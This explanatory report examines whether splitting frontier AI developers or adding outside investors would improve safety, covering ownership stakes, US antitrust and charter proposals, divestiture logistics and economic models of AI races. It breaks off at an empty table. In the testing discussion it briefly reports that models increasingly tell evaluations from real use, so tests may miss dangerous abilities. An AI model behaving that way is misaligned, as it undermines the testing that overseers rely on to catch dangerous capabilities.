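# Breaking Up Frontier AI Developers or Bringing In Outside Investors: Effects on Safety

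## What structural interventions are and who owns the frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known American-owned examples. A developer's safety practices are the steps it takes to prevent serious harm: testing models for dangerous abilities, guarding them against theft, limiting or delaying releases, responding to incidents, and assigning staff and computing power to that work. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that AI could lead to new biological weapons and could outgrow human understanding and control, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Most proposals for stronger safety practices add rules or policies without changing the company's structure. Governments and critics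 have also proposed changing the company itself, either by splitting it up or by admitting outside investors with a say in its decisions.

A split or a new investor should be judged by whether it leads to better safety practices and lower total risk than internal reform of the same company would over the same period. The company and period have to be the same because other things change too. A developer that takes on a new investor one year may test its models more thoroughly the next, but by then its models will be more capable, and its rivals or its government may have raised their standards. The new investor deserves credit only for improvement beyond what the board would have achieved with the old owners. No government has yet broken up a frontier developer to make it safer, so most of the evidence has to come from economic models and other industries.

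### The main terms

A *structural intervention* changes what a company owns or who owns it. An example is an order that Google sell its shares in Anthropic. *Internal reform* changes a company's board, policies, staffing or procedures, but not its ownership or boundaries. An example is a developer inviting outside evaluators to work in its offices.

*Divestiture* is the sale or spin-off of part of a company, by choice or by order. If Alphabet, Google's parent, turned Google DeepMind into an independent company, Alphabet would be the *residual unit*, meaning the company that remains, and DeepMind would be the *separated unit*. A *horizontal split* divides one developer into two or more competitors, such as two successors to OpenAI that each train their own models. *Vertical separation* puts different stages of supply under different owners. Spinning off DeepMind would also be a vertical separation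 if Alphabet kept its cloud business, which rents out computing power from its data centres.

A *strategic investor* has a business interest in the developer beyond the return on its shares. Amazon is a strategic investor in Anthropic because it also sells Anthropic cloud computing. T. Rowe Price, a fund manager that joined OpenAI's funding round of November 2026, is a financial investor.

### Who owns and who controls each developer

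Anthropic separates ownership from control. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, the company is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such a company to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold another special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Neither share carries a claim on profits.

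By contrast, Anthropic's strategic partners Amazon and Google will own 14.7 percent and 13.7 percent of the company after the listing, all in non-voting stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's share would rise to 23.8 percent if it converted all of its notes, which are loans that can turn into stock.

The trust is a borderline case under the definitions above. It fits internal reform better than structural intervention because it changes who picks the directors but not who the economic owners are. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

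OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. Fortune (2025) reported that the restructuring gave Microsoft 27 percent of the shares and access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, and that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply cloud computing. The Foundation held 26 percent. Both stakes have probably shrunk since, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, so the new money bought about 14 percent of the company. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) lists commitments early that year of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia, the chip designer, and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group.

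OpenAI also filed confidential paperwork for an IPO in June 2026, but said that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). It later delayed the listing. Its president, Greg Brockman, expects the company to be ready to list in 2027 (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*).

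The other three developers are part of larger companies. xAI merged with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That listing concentrated power with Musk, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* noted. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta's AI unit belongs to Meta. An outside investor could buy a stake in one of these three AI businesses alone only after a divestiture.

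The position as of December 2026 is as follows.

| Developer | Main owners | Who controls it | Legal form | Main computing supplier | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft (27%) and OpenAI Foundation (26%) in October 2025; large 2026 investors are Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank | OpenAI Foundation | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Microsoft, no longer exclusive | Private; confidential filing in June 2026, listing delayed |
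| Anthropic | Amazon (14.7%), Google (13.7%), founders, staff, other investors | Long-Term Benefit Trust (board majority) and the seven founders (50.1% of general votes) | Public benefit corporation | Google and Amazon | Nasdaq, since 19 November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet, whose founders hold shares with extra votes | Unit of a conventional corporation | Google's own data centres | Through Alphabet |
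| Meta's AI unit | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | Unit of a conventional corporation | Mostly Meta's own data centres | Through Meta |
| xAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk | Unit of a conventional corporation | Mostly its own data centres | Through SpaceX, since June 2026 |

A few large technology companies own stakes in competing frontier developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, which trains its own frontier models, committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic in April 2026, of which $30 billion depends on milestones (Nolan, 2026). Much of this money returns to the investors as revenue. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud, about $114.5 billion on Google's and $44.9 billion on Microsoft's over seven to ten years, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and it must pay for many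 portions of its supply agreements even if it doesn't use them.

A horizontal split of OpenAI or Anthropic would leave these ties in place unless the breakup order dealt with them separately, because both halves would still need computing power and the likely sellers already own shares in them. A supplier of that size also has some power even without a vote.

### Whether any developer is dominant

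Legal scholars disagree about whether AI has a dominant developer to break up, though breakup proposals often assume that it does. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI has the makings of a *natural monopoly*, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. A company pays the large cost of training a leading model once, and each answer the model then gives costs little. If training costs F and each answer costs c, one company pays F + cQ to supply Q answers, while two companies that split the market pay 2F + cQ. Narechania adds that a popular model brings in data from its users, which improve the model and so attract more users. On this view, a small early lead could become permanent, and governments should act before it does, for example by regulating prices and quality or by funding a public competitor.

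Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject both arguments in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*'s Headnotes. On cost, they argue that F should be judged against the size of the market. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, with roughly $5 billion for answering users and more than $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, a second company that repeated the training would raise the total cost from $6 billion to $7 billion, which a growing market can support.

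Followers also pay much less than leaders. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months, an eightfold fall in two years. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a stronger model for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib also argue that user data has become less important since developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems whose answers a program can check.

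The cost argument doesn't fully support the claim in the essay's title. As long as one company has capacity to spare and each answer costs the same, one company is cheaper than two for any F above zero. Goldstein and Salib have shown only that the waste from competition is small. They come close to granting this when they imagine a railway whose track halves in price every eight months, where a second line would still be wasteful, but less so each year.

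Their evidence from the market is better. In the two to three years before they wrote, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had each had a plausible claim to the best model. Revenue has shifted as well. Anthropic took in $41 million in all of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), while OpenAI took in about $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Goldstein and Salib point out that a regulator looking for the dominant developer in 2017 would have picked Google. In 2023 it would probably have picked OpenAI, and by late 2026 it would be hard to defend any single choice.

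There is also some evidence for the other side. Goldstein and Salib count the cost of single training runs, but by November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, or about thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Some of that capacity will serve customers, so the total doesn't directly measure the cost of entering the market. Still, a newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier, rather than six months behind it, now needs very rich backers, of whom there are few.

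Goldstein and Salib accept that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated than models, and they leave ties between the layers out of their analysis. The economic case for vertical separation can therefore rest on the position of chip and cloud suppliers, even if no model developer is dominant. The case for a horizontal split is weaker on these facts, whatever legal route a government uses.

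Goldstein and Salib judge market power by its effect on prices, quality and innovation, so none of this settles the safety question. For safety, the lag between leaders and followers may matter more than market share. If followers can match a leading model within six months at a fraction of the cost, withholding a dangerous model delays the danger by only months, whoever owns the leader.

### Stated practices, conduct and combined risk

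People who argue about ownership and safety often switch between three different outcomes without saying so. One is a company's stated practices, which are what it promises in public. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with guidance from over 100 experts, found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risk as its models improve, and most such efforts remain voluntary.

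It is unclear exactly what Anthropic has promised about slowing development. On the day its shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow the frontier only as part of an industry-wide effort. The two positions are compatible if the pledge covers delays to a particular unsafe model and the prospectus covers the general speed of development. An investor or regulator who wanted to enforce the pledge would need to know whether it covers only such delays or the general speed as well.

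Actual conduct is what the company does. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Outsiders can partly check such conduct. Testing is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a company may run every test it promised and still miss a dangerous ability. A new owner who demands more testing would improve conduct, but might reduce risk by less than one would expect from the number of tests.

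The combined risk from all companies can rise even as each company becomes safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that one developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. A horizontal split turns it into two companies with better practices and a 1.2 percent chance each. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.012)², or about 2.4 percent. The split lowers the combined risk only if each new company's risk falls to about half the original. Shared flaws would reduce the combined risk, because the two companies' failures would tend to coincide, while a race between them could increase it.

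In a September 2026 essay, Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down, arguing that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety research (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). One careful company cannot gain that time by slowing down alone if the others keep their pace.

Anthropic's founding is the closest the industry has come to a split over safety. Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI after disagreements about safety and founded the new company in 2021, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). OpenAI sold nothing, so this was not a divestiture. The result looks good on stated practices, since Anthropic has a public benefit charter and a trust that picks most of its board. The effect on combined risk is less clear,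 because the departure also added a frontier competitor whose core business plan, on Mowshowitz's reading, is to use AI to build better AI. Amodei turned down a proposal to merge the two companies in 2023. A fair comparison with internal reform would require knowing how OpenAI would have behaved if the seven had stayed, which is unknown.

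## How a breakup would be ordered and what would be divided

Anthropic's founders split from OpenAI by resigning, and Alphabet could spin off Google DeepMind if its controlling shareholders wanted to, but a government needs legal authority to split a developer against its owners' wishes. US law offers three routes: a monopolization case, a challenge to a past merger, and a new statute. The first two are antitrust suits, in which the government has to prove harm to competition. Congress could pass a statute without proving this.

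### Monopolization cases

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 federal law, prohibits monopolization. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a group of states usually brings the case, and a federal district judge decides it. The government must define a market and show that the company has monopoly power there, meaning the power to raise prices or shut out competitors. It must also show that the company gained or kept that power by excluding rivals, because winning with a better product is legal. If the government proves both, the judge holds a second round of hearings on the remedy.

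Poor safety is not part of this test, so a developer could stop all testing for dangerous abilities without breaking the Sherman Act. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from a society of engineers, who had agreed not to bid against each other on price and claimed that such bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition and that judges could not weigh it against safety case by case. Safety can still matter indirectly, because falling quality, like rising prices, can be a sign of market power. A government lawyer might cite neglected testing as evidence that a developer's customers have nowhere else to go, but the judge would also have to find that the developer had excluded rivals.

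Winning at trial doesn't guarantee a breakup either. In June 2000 a district judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for the Windows operating system and one for its other software. The D.C. Circuit (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed that Microsoft had broken the law in some respects but threw out the breakup, partly because the judge had held no hearing on the evidence for a split, and sent the case to a different judge. It also wanted clearer proof of a "significant causal connection" between Microsoft's illegal conduct and its monopoly. In a later opinion for the same court, Chief Judge Ginsburg described the task as finding a remedy "tailored to fit the wrong". If a frontier developer had kept rivals out through exclusive cloud contracts, for example, the natural remedy would be to cancel the contracts, not to divide the laboratory that trains its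 models.

Judge Amit Mehta applied the same reasoning to Google. He had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally kept its monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine on iPhones. The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and also its Android operating system if other remedies failed. He refused both requests on 2 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case* explains that the government had not shown a strong enough causal connection between Chrome and the monopoly, or that milder remedies would fail without a sale. Mehta wrote that the government had "overreached", because Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose any illegal restraint (quoted in NTD's *Federal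 Judge Orders Google to Share Data With Search Competitors*).

Google must instead share search data with competitors and stop signing exclusive distribution contracts. These remedies took effect in February 2026, but as of May Google had not yet had to hand over any data, because nobody had settled the licence terms or privacy safeguards (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling*, 2026). In late October Mehta said he was increasingly concerned about the delays (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). Google has appealed the whole ruling. The government has asked the appeals court to consider banning the default payments too (Perlman, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*, 2026).

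In the search case, the US government also came the closest it has yet to seeking a change in who owns a frontier developer. In November 2024 the Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including its shares in Anthropic. The department dropped the request in March 2025, saying that a forced sale could have unintended consequences in a changing field, and asked only for advance notice of future investments. It seems to have worried more about the effect on AI companies of losing an investor than about the difficulty of a sale, since shares are much easier to sell than a web browser. The original request was meant to protect competition in search and had nothing to do with Anthropic's safety practices.

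The government had better facts in a second case, about advertising technology, but still failed to win a breakup. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized two markets, including one for ad exchanges, where its product is AdX. The Justice Department distinguished AdX from Chrome, which it said was neither a monopoly nor part of the illegal conduct. In an opinion dated 2 September 2026 and unsealed two weeks later, Brinkema refused to order Google to sell AdX. According to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, she found that lawful factors, such as sustained investment, had contributed substantially to Google's position. The government had also failed to name a viable buyer.

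Brinkema's treatment of trust matters most for safety. The government had argued that Google couldn't be trusted to run AdX fairly after years of illegal conduct. National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case* quotes her answer that "lack of trust alone" cannot justify a divestiture. People who want to break up AI developers for safety often similarly argue that outsiders can't trust a developer's promises. On Brinkema's reasoning, a court would respond by ordering supervision. Her order gives a monitor access to Google's documents, employees and source code, and the judgment will last six years. A monitor with that much access to a frontier developer could be very useful for safety, but an antitrust court would appoint one only to check that the company was competing fairly.

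Google is appealing this ruling too (Perlman 2026, *Google Will Seek To Pause Ad Tech Case For DOJ Appeal*). Counting the Meta case below, the federal agencies have now lost all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The last monopolization case to split an American company of similar importance was against the telephone company AT&T, which agreed to the breakup in a settlement. The breakup happened in January 1984, just over nine years after the lawsuit was filed in November 1974.

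### Challenges to past mergers

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The government must show that the deal is likely to harm competition in some market, but not that the buyer is already a monopolist. It can sue years after the deal closed. A federal judge can decide the case, or the FTC can try it in its own administrative court, subject to appeal. Safety is again relevant only if it affects competition. If the challenge succeeds, divestiture is the usual remedy, because it undoes the purchase that caused the harm.

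The FTC's case against Meta combined the first two routes. The agency sued in 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, but it brought a monopolization claim and so had to prove that Meta held a monopoly. A judge ruled in November 2025 that Meta did not, and the FTC appealed (Verdict, *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*). The FTC argues in part that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not at the time of the trial (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). Meta replies that TikTok and YouTube compete with it now (Koenig, 2026, *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*). The D.C. Circuit will hear arguments in both the Meta and the Google search appeals in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

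This dispute over timing would matter even more in AI. The Meta case took about five years to reach judgment, and the leading AI developer has changed more than once in that time. If a government sued the leader today, the company might have fallen behind by trial. That would be less of a problem if the FTC wins its appeal.

There are also few AI mergers to undo, because OpenAI and Anthropic grew mostly without buying other companies. Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind is one candidate. The minority stakes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia hold in OpenAI or Anthropic are others, since Section 7 also covers purchases of part of a company. The law exempts shares that a buyer holds solely as an investment and doesn't use to reduce competition. Google could claim this exemption for its non-voting stock in Anthropic, but the government could reply that Google also competes with Anthropic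 and sells it computing power.

### A new statute

Congress can separate businesses that have broken no law, as it did with commercial and investment banking in the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, proposes something similar for AI. Her National AI Charter Act framework, released on 1 October 2026, would require every AI company to hold a federal charter (Swenson, 2026, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, a release from her office). The framework has not been introduced as a bill (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*).

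Congress would approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve those of smaller companies. Each charter would need reapproval after ten years. A company could own AI infrastructure, such as data centres, or AI systems, but not both. It could not run a search engine or a social network, hold shares in other AI companies, or share directors with another company. (The Clayton Act already stops one person from serving as a director of two competing companies in most cases.) Every board would have seats for a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in government facilities before release.

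The framework doesn't define "AI company" or explain how the ownership rules would apply to particular corporate structures, Broadband Breakfast notes. Read literally, it would affect every large American developer. Google would have to separate its models from its data centres and its search engine, and Meta would have to separate its AI unit from Facebook and Instagram. The ban on cross-equity stakes would probably force the cloud companies to sell their shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Jayapal confirmed part of this reading on 1 December. When asked, she said Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, would have to choose between its infrastructure and its AI systems and divest one, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026).

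The framework's ownership changes mostly address competition. Jayapal argues that separating infrastructure from models would stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. The government could also order a company to separate if it used its dominance to suppress competitors or lock in users. Companies that endanger the public would instead be shut down, according to the release. Congress could adopt the pre-release tests and the safety seats without splitting any company. If it adopted everything at once and safety improved, it would be hard to tell how much the splits had contributed.

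The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises concentrated power in technology, lists several ways to separate the industry in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. The government could keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers train. It could make large technology companies sell their cloud businesses. It could also keep model developers out of other AI markets, or stop chip designers from investing in developers. The first option would separate DeepMind from Google's cloud business, while the second would let Alphabet keep both DeepMind and its search engine if it sold the cloud business. Jayapal's framework would require both separations. AI Now's options are competition policies and include nothing like her safety seats.

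An earlier report, *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024), recommended a more gradual approach to computing power. It urged governments to make dominant suppliers serve all customers on equal terms and to separate them structurally only where necessary. It also aimed mainly to keep the market open. A cloud supplier that has to treat all customers equally might even find it harder to refuse a careless developer, unless the rule made an exception for safety.

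According to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*, Jayapal's framework has influential support, including from former FTC chair Lina Khan, but President Trump has publicly opposed legislative restrictions on the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Their Senate majority is four short of the 60 votes that most bills need there. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member votes.

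Other AI bills are more modest. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help build new models, Lau and colleagues report. Her bill would regulate developers without changing who owns them. A law forcing companies to separate therefore looks unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless a serious accident changes many Republicans' minds.

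### Separating Google DeepMind from Alphabet

A court would be less likely than Congress to order Alphabet to give up DeepMind. Under the reasoning in the Chrome ruling, the government would have to show that DeepMind helped Google gain or keep an illegal monopoly. A challenge to Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind would also be difficult. Google merged DeepMind with its in-house research team, Google Brain, in 2023, so it could not simply hand back the company it bought.

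The order would first have to settle who would own the new company. Alphabet could give the shares to its own shareholders, but if DeepMind copied Alphabet's share classes, Alphabet's founders would keep their extra votes in both companies. Alphabet could instead sell DeepMind, but few buyers could afford it, and the richest are other large technology companies, which might be worse owners for both competition and safety. DeepMind could also sell shares to the public, as Anthropic has done.

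Next, the order would have to divide what DeepMind and the rest of Google now share.

| What must be allocated | A likely arrangement | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | DeepMind owns them; Alphabet keeps a copy or buys access | Thieves have more targets; Alphabet can remove safeguards from its copy |
| Training code | Each company takes a copy | Alphabet trains rival models; safety tools fail outside Google's internal systems |
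| Chips and cloud contracts | DeepMind rents capacity from Alphabet | Alphabet keeps its power over DeepMind as a supplier; DeepMind cuts safety research to save on computing |
| Data | Both companies take the training data; Alphabet keeps its users' data | Privacy rules delay transfers; DeepMind loses sight of how people misuse its models in Google's products |
| Safety and security staff | Employees follow their current work, if they agree | Specialists resign, or all of them end up at one company |
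| Incident records | Both companies take the full archive | Lawyers hold records back to limit liability; a leak would show attackers how to defeat safeguards |
| Legal commitments | DeepMind signs Google's safety commitments and testing agreements again | Promises lapse in the meantime; neither company accepts responsibility for older models |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Google uses DeepMind's Gemini models in its search engine and many other products, so Alphabet would want to keep a copy. Suppose, with invented figures, that thieves have a 1 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from Alphabet and a 3 percent chance of stealing them from a newly independent DeepMind with a smaller security team. If both companies hold the weights and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 −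 0.99 × 0.97, or about 4 percent, which is four times the risk before the split. Alphabet could instead buy answers from DeepMind without holding the weights, lowering the chance to about 3 percent. Even then, DeepMind would probably run the models in Alphabet's data centres for years, so the weights would still be there.

The split could create a new competitor if Alphabet kept its chips, a copy of the training code and enough researchers to train its own successor to Gemini. A vertical separation would then have the same result as a horizontal split, and the two frontier developers might race each other harder than before. To prevent this, the order would have to ban Alphabet from training frontier models. Jayapal's framework would do so for as long as Alphabet owned data centres. A court might set a time limit, as Brinkema did in the advertising case.

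Moving the code could also take years. AdX depends on Google infrastructure with more than 100 million lines of code, and Brinkema noted that migrations of similar size have taken five to eight years, whereas Google could make the changes she ordered within 15 months. DeepMind's code may be easier to move, since it doesn't run a live advertising market. But if moving it also took five to eight years, and a lawsuit begun in early 2027 lasted as long as the Meta case, the separation would end between 2037 and 2040, not counting appeals. A statute would avoid the years in court, but the code would still have to be moved. Internal reform could begin at once, so a split would have to bring large benefits to make up for the delay.

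Safety staff are harder to allocate than code, because neither a judge nor Congress can make an employee stay. For example, the team that tests whether Google's models could help someone make biological weapons might have twelve people, only two of them virologists. If both virologists join DeepMind, Alphabet can still run the tests but may misread the results. If one leaves the industry, as people often do when a company reorganises, one of the two companies will have no virologist. Most of Google's security engineers, who protect DeepMind along with the rest of Google, would probably stay with Alphabet. The order could require Alphabet to keep protecting DeepMind under contract until DeepMind has its own team, but DeepMind would then depend on a former parent that might also be a competitor.

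Even with good staff on both sides, a split would make it legally harder for the two companies to slow down together. Today one Google executive can delay a model in every product. If both companies trained frontier models after a split, the same delay would require an agreement between competitors, which Section 1 of the Sherman Act may prohibit. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the National Society of Professional Engineers had violated that section by banning competitive bidding, although the society argued that the ban protected public safety. A delay tied to a specific danger would be easier to defend than that ban, but company lawyers might still advise against it. An order that split a developer for safety would therefore need to specify which safety agreements the two companies could make. Congress would have more freedom to grant such an exemption by statute than a court would.

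## How the number of competing developers changes the incentive to be careful

Antitrust law might prevent two successor companies from agreeing to slow down, but that would matter little if neither wanted to. A horizontal split changes how much each company gains from speed. Economists and AI researchers have modelled races between developers since 2016, and in most of their models, developers take less care as their number grows. The size of this effect varies between models, and a real breakup would violate several of the models' assumptions.

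### The first model of an AI race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman began this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper on making AI companies share very large profits, builds on their set-up, in which several teams compete to be first to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and μ, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which slows it down. In the original model, the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Teams also differ in their *enmity*, e, which is how much they mind a rival winning safely. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

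Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the runner-up's expected payoff is s(1 − e). The runner-up could instead cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, for a payoff of about s − Δ. It prefers to lose as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses s = 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

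Adding teams shrinks the expected lead. If the capabilities of n teams are spread evenly at random between 0 and μ, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1). If μ and e both equal 1, the average chance of disaster is therefore 67 percent with two teams and 80 percent with four.

The lead also depends on which company a government breaks up. If it divided the leading developer into two equal halves, Δ would fall to zero, and in this model neither half would take any precautions. If it weakened the runner-up instead, the leader could take more precautions without falling behind. The prediction of no precautions is too extreme to take literally, because real developers don't choose their safety level once and then wait for a single winner. But in this model, the riskiest split is one that produces two evenly matched rivals at the frontier.

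### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models something closer to a breakup. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so development is faster and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives.

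Breaking up firms can make an industry faster even if each new firm is slower than its parent. Suppose two firms each have 50 units of computing power and use 20 for speed and 30 for safety. A government then splits each firm in two, and each of the four successors uses 15 of its 25 units for speed and 10 for safety. The industry's total for speed rises from 40 units to 60, and its total for safety falls from 60 to 40.

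The model also has a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

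Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk reverses when the number of firms passes a critical size. Extra resources can lower the risk when there are few firms, because developers spend part of them on safety, but they raise it when there are many. Cutting a developer's funding could therefore make it less safe in a small industry and safer in a crowded one. It is hard to tell which case applies today because the critical size depends on the value of winning and the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well.

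Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation into fewer, larger firms can improve welfare in some environments. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. A horizontal split would do roughly the opposite, because it adds competitors.

A government project that put safety ahead of speed would add a competitor, but it could also lead private firms to be more cautious. A breakup might have the same effect if the separated unit had a public owner or a charter that required it to go slowly. An ordinary spin-off with shareholders to satisfy would only add another competitor to the race.

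### How much risk must fall before a lab slows down

Gan (2026) quantifies the incentive to race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable, devotes 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

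During this period there is a *hazard*, a monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes. The monthly rates add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the usual mathematical constant. Delay gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also means more months of exposure to dangerous systems. In Gan's main scenario the extra research matters more, so delay lowers H. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month would cut H by at least

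Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB).

N is the number of labs. The monthly discount rate, r, measures how much value a lab loses when its profits arrive a month later. Π is the commercial prize for winning the race, and B is the value each lab keeps if there is no catastrophe, whoever wins. The parameter κ measures how much a head start helps. Each month ahead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ, so at κ = 7.5 percent, a one-year lead multiplies them by about 2.5.

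The first term contains the *hazard externality*, the part of the risk from a lab's speed that the lab ignores because it falls on others. A single owner of the industry would accept a month's delay if it cut the hazard by r. A competing lab bears only one Nth of the hazard it adds but the full loss from its own delay, so it requires a cut N times as large. The second term comes from the contest for the prize. When there are more labs, each lab has more rivals to take the prize from or lose it to.

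Gan sets Π = 3B, r = 0.25 percent and κ = 7.5 percent a month. The hurdle then rises with each added lab.

| Labs | Nr (% a month) | Contest term (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Modelled probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
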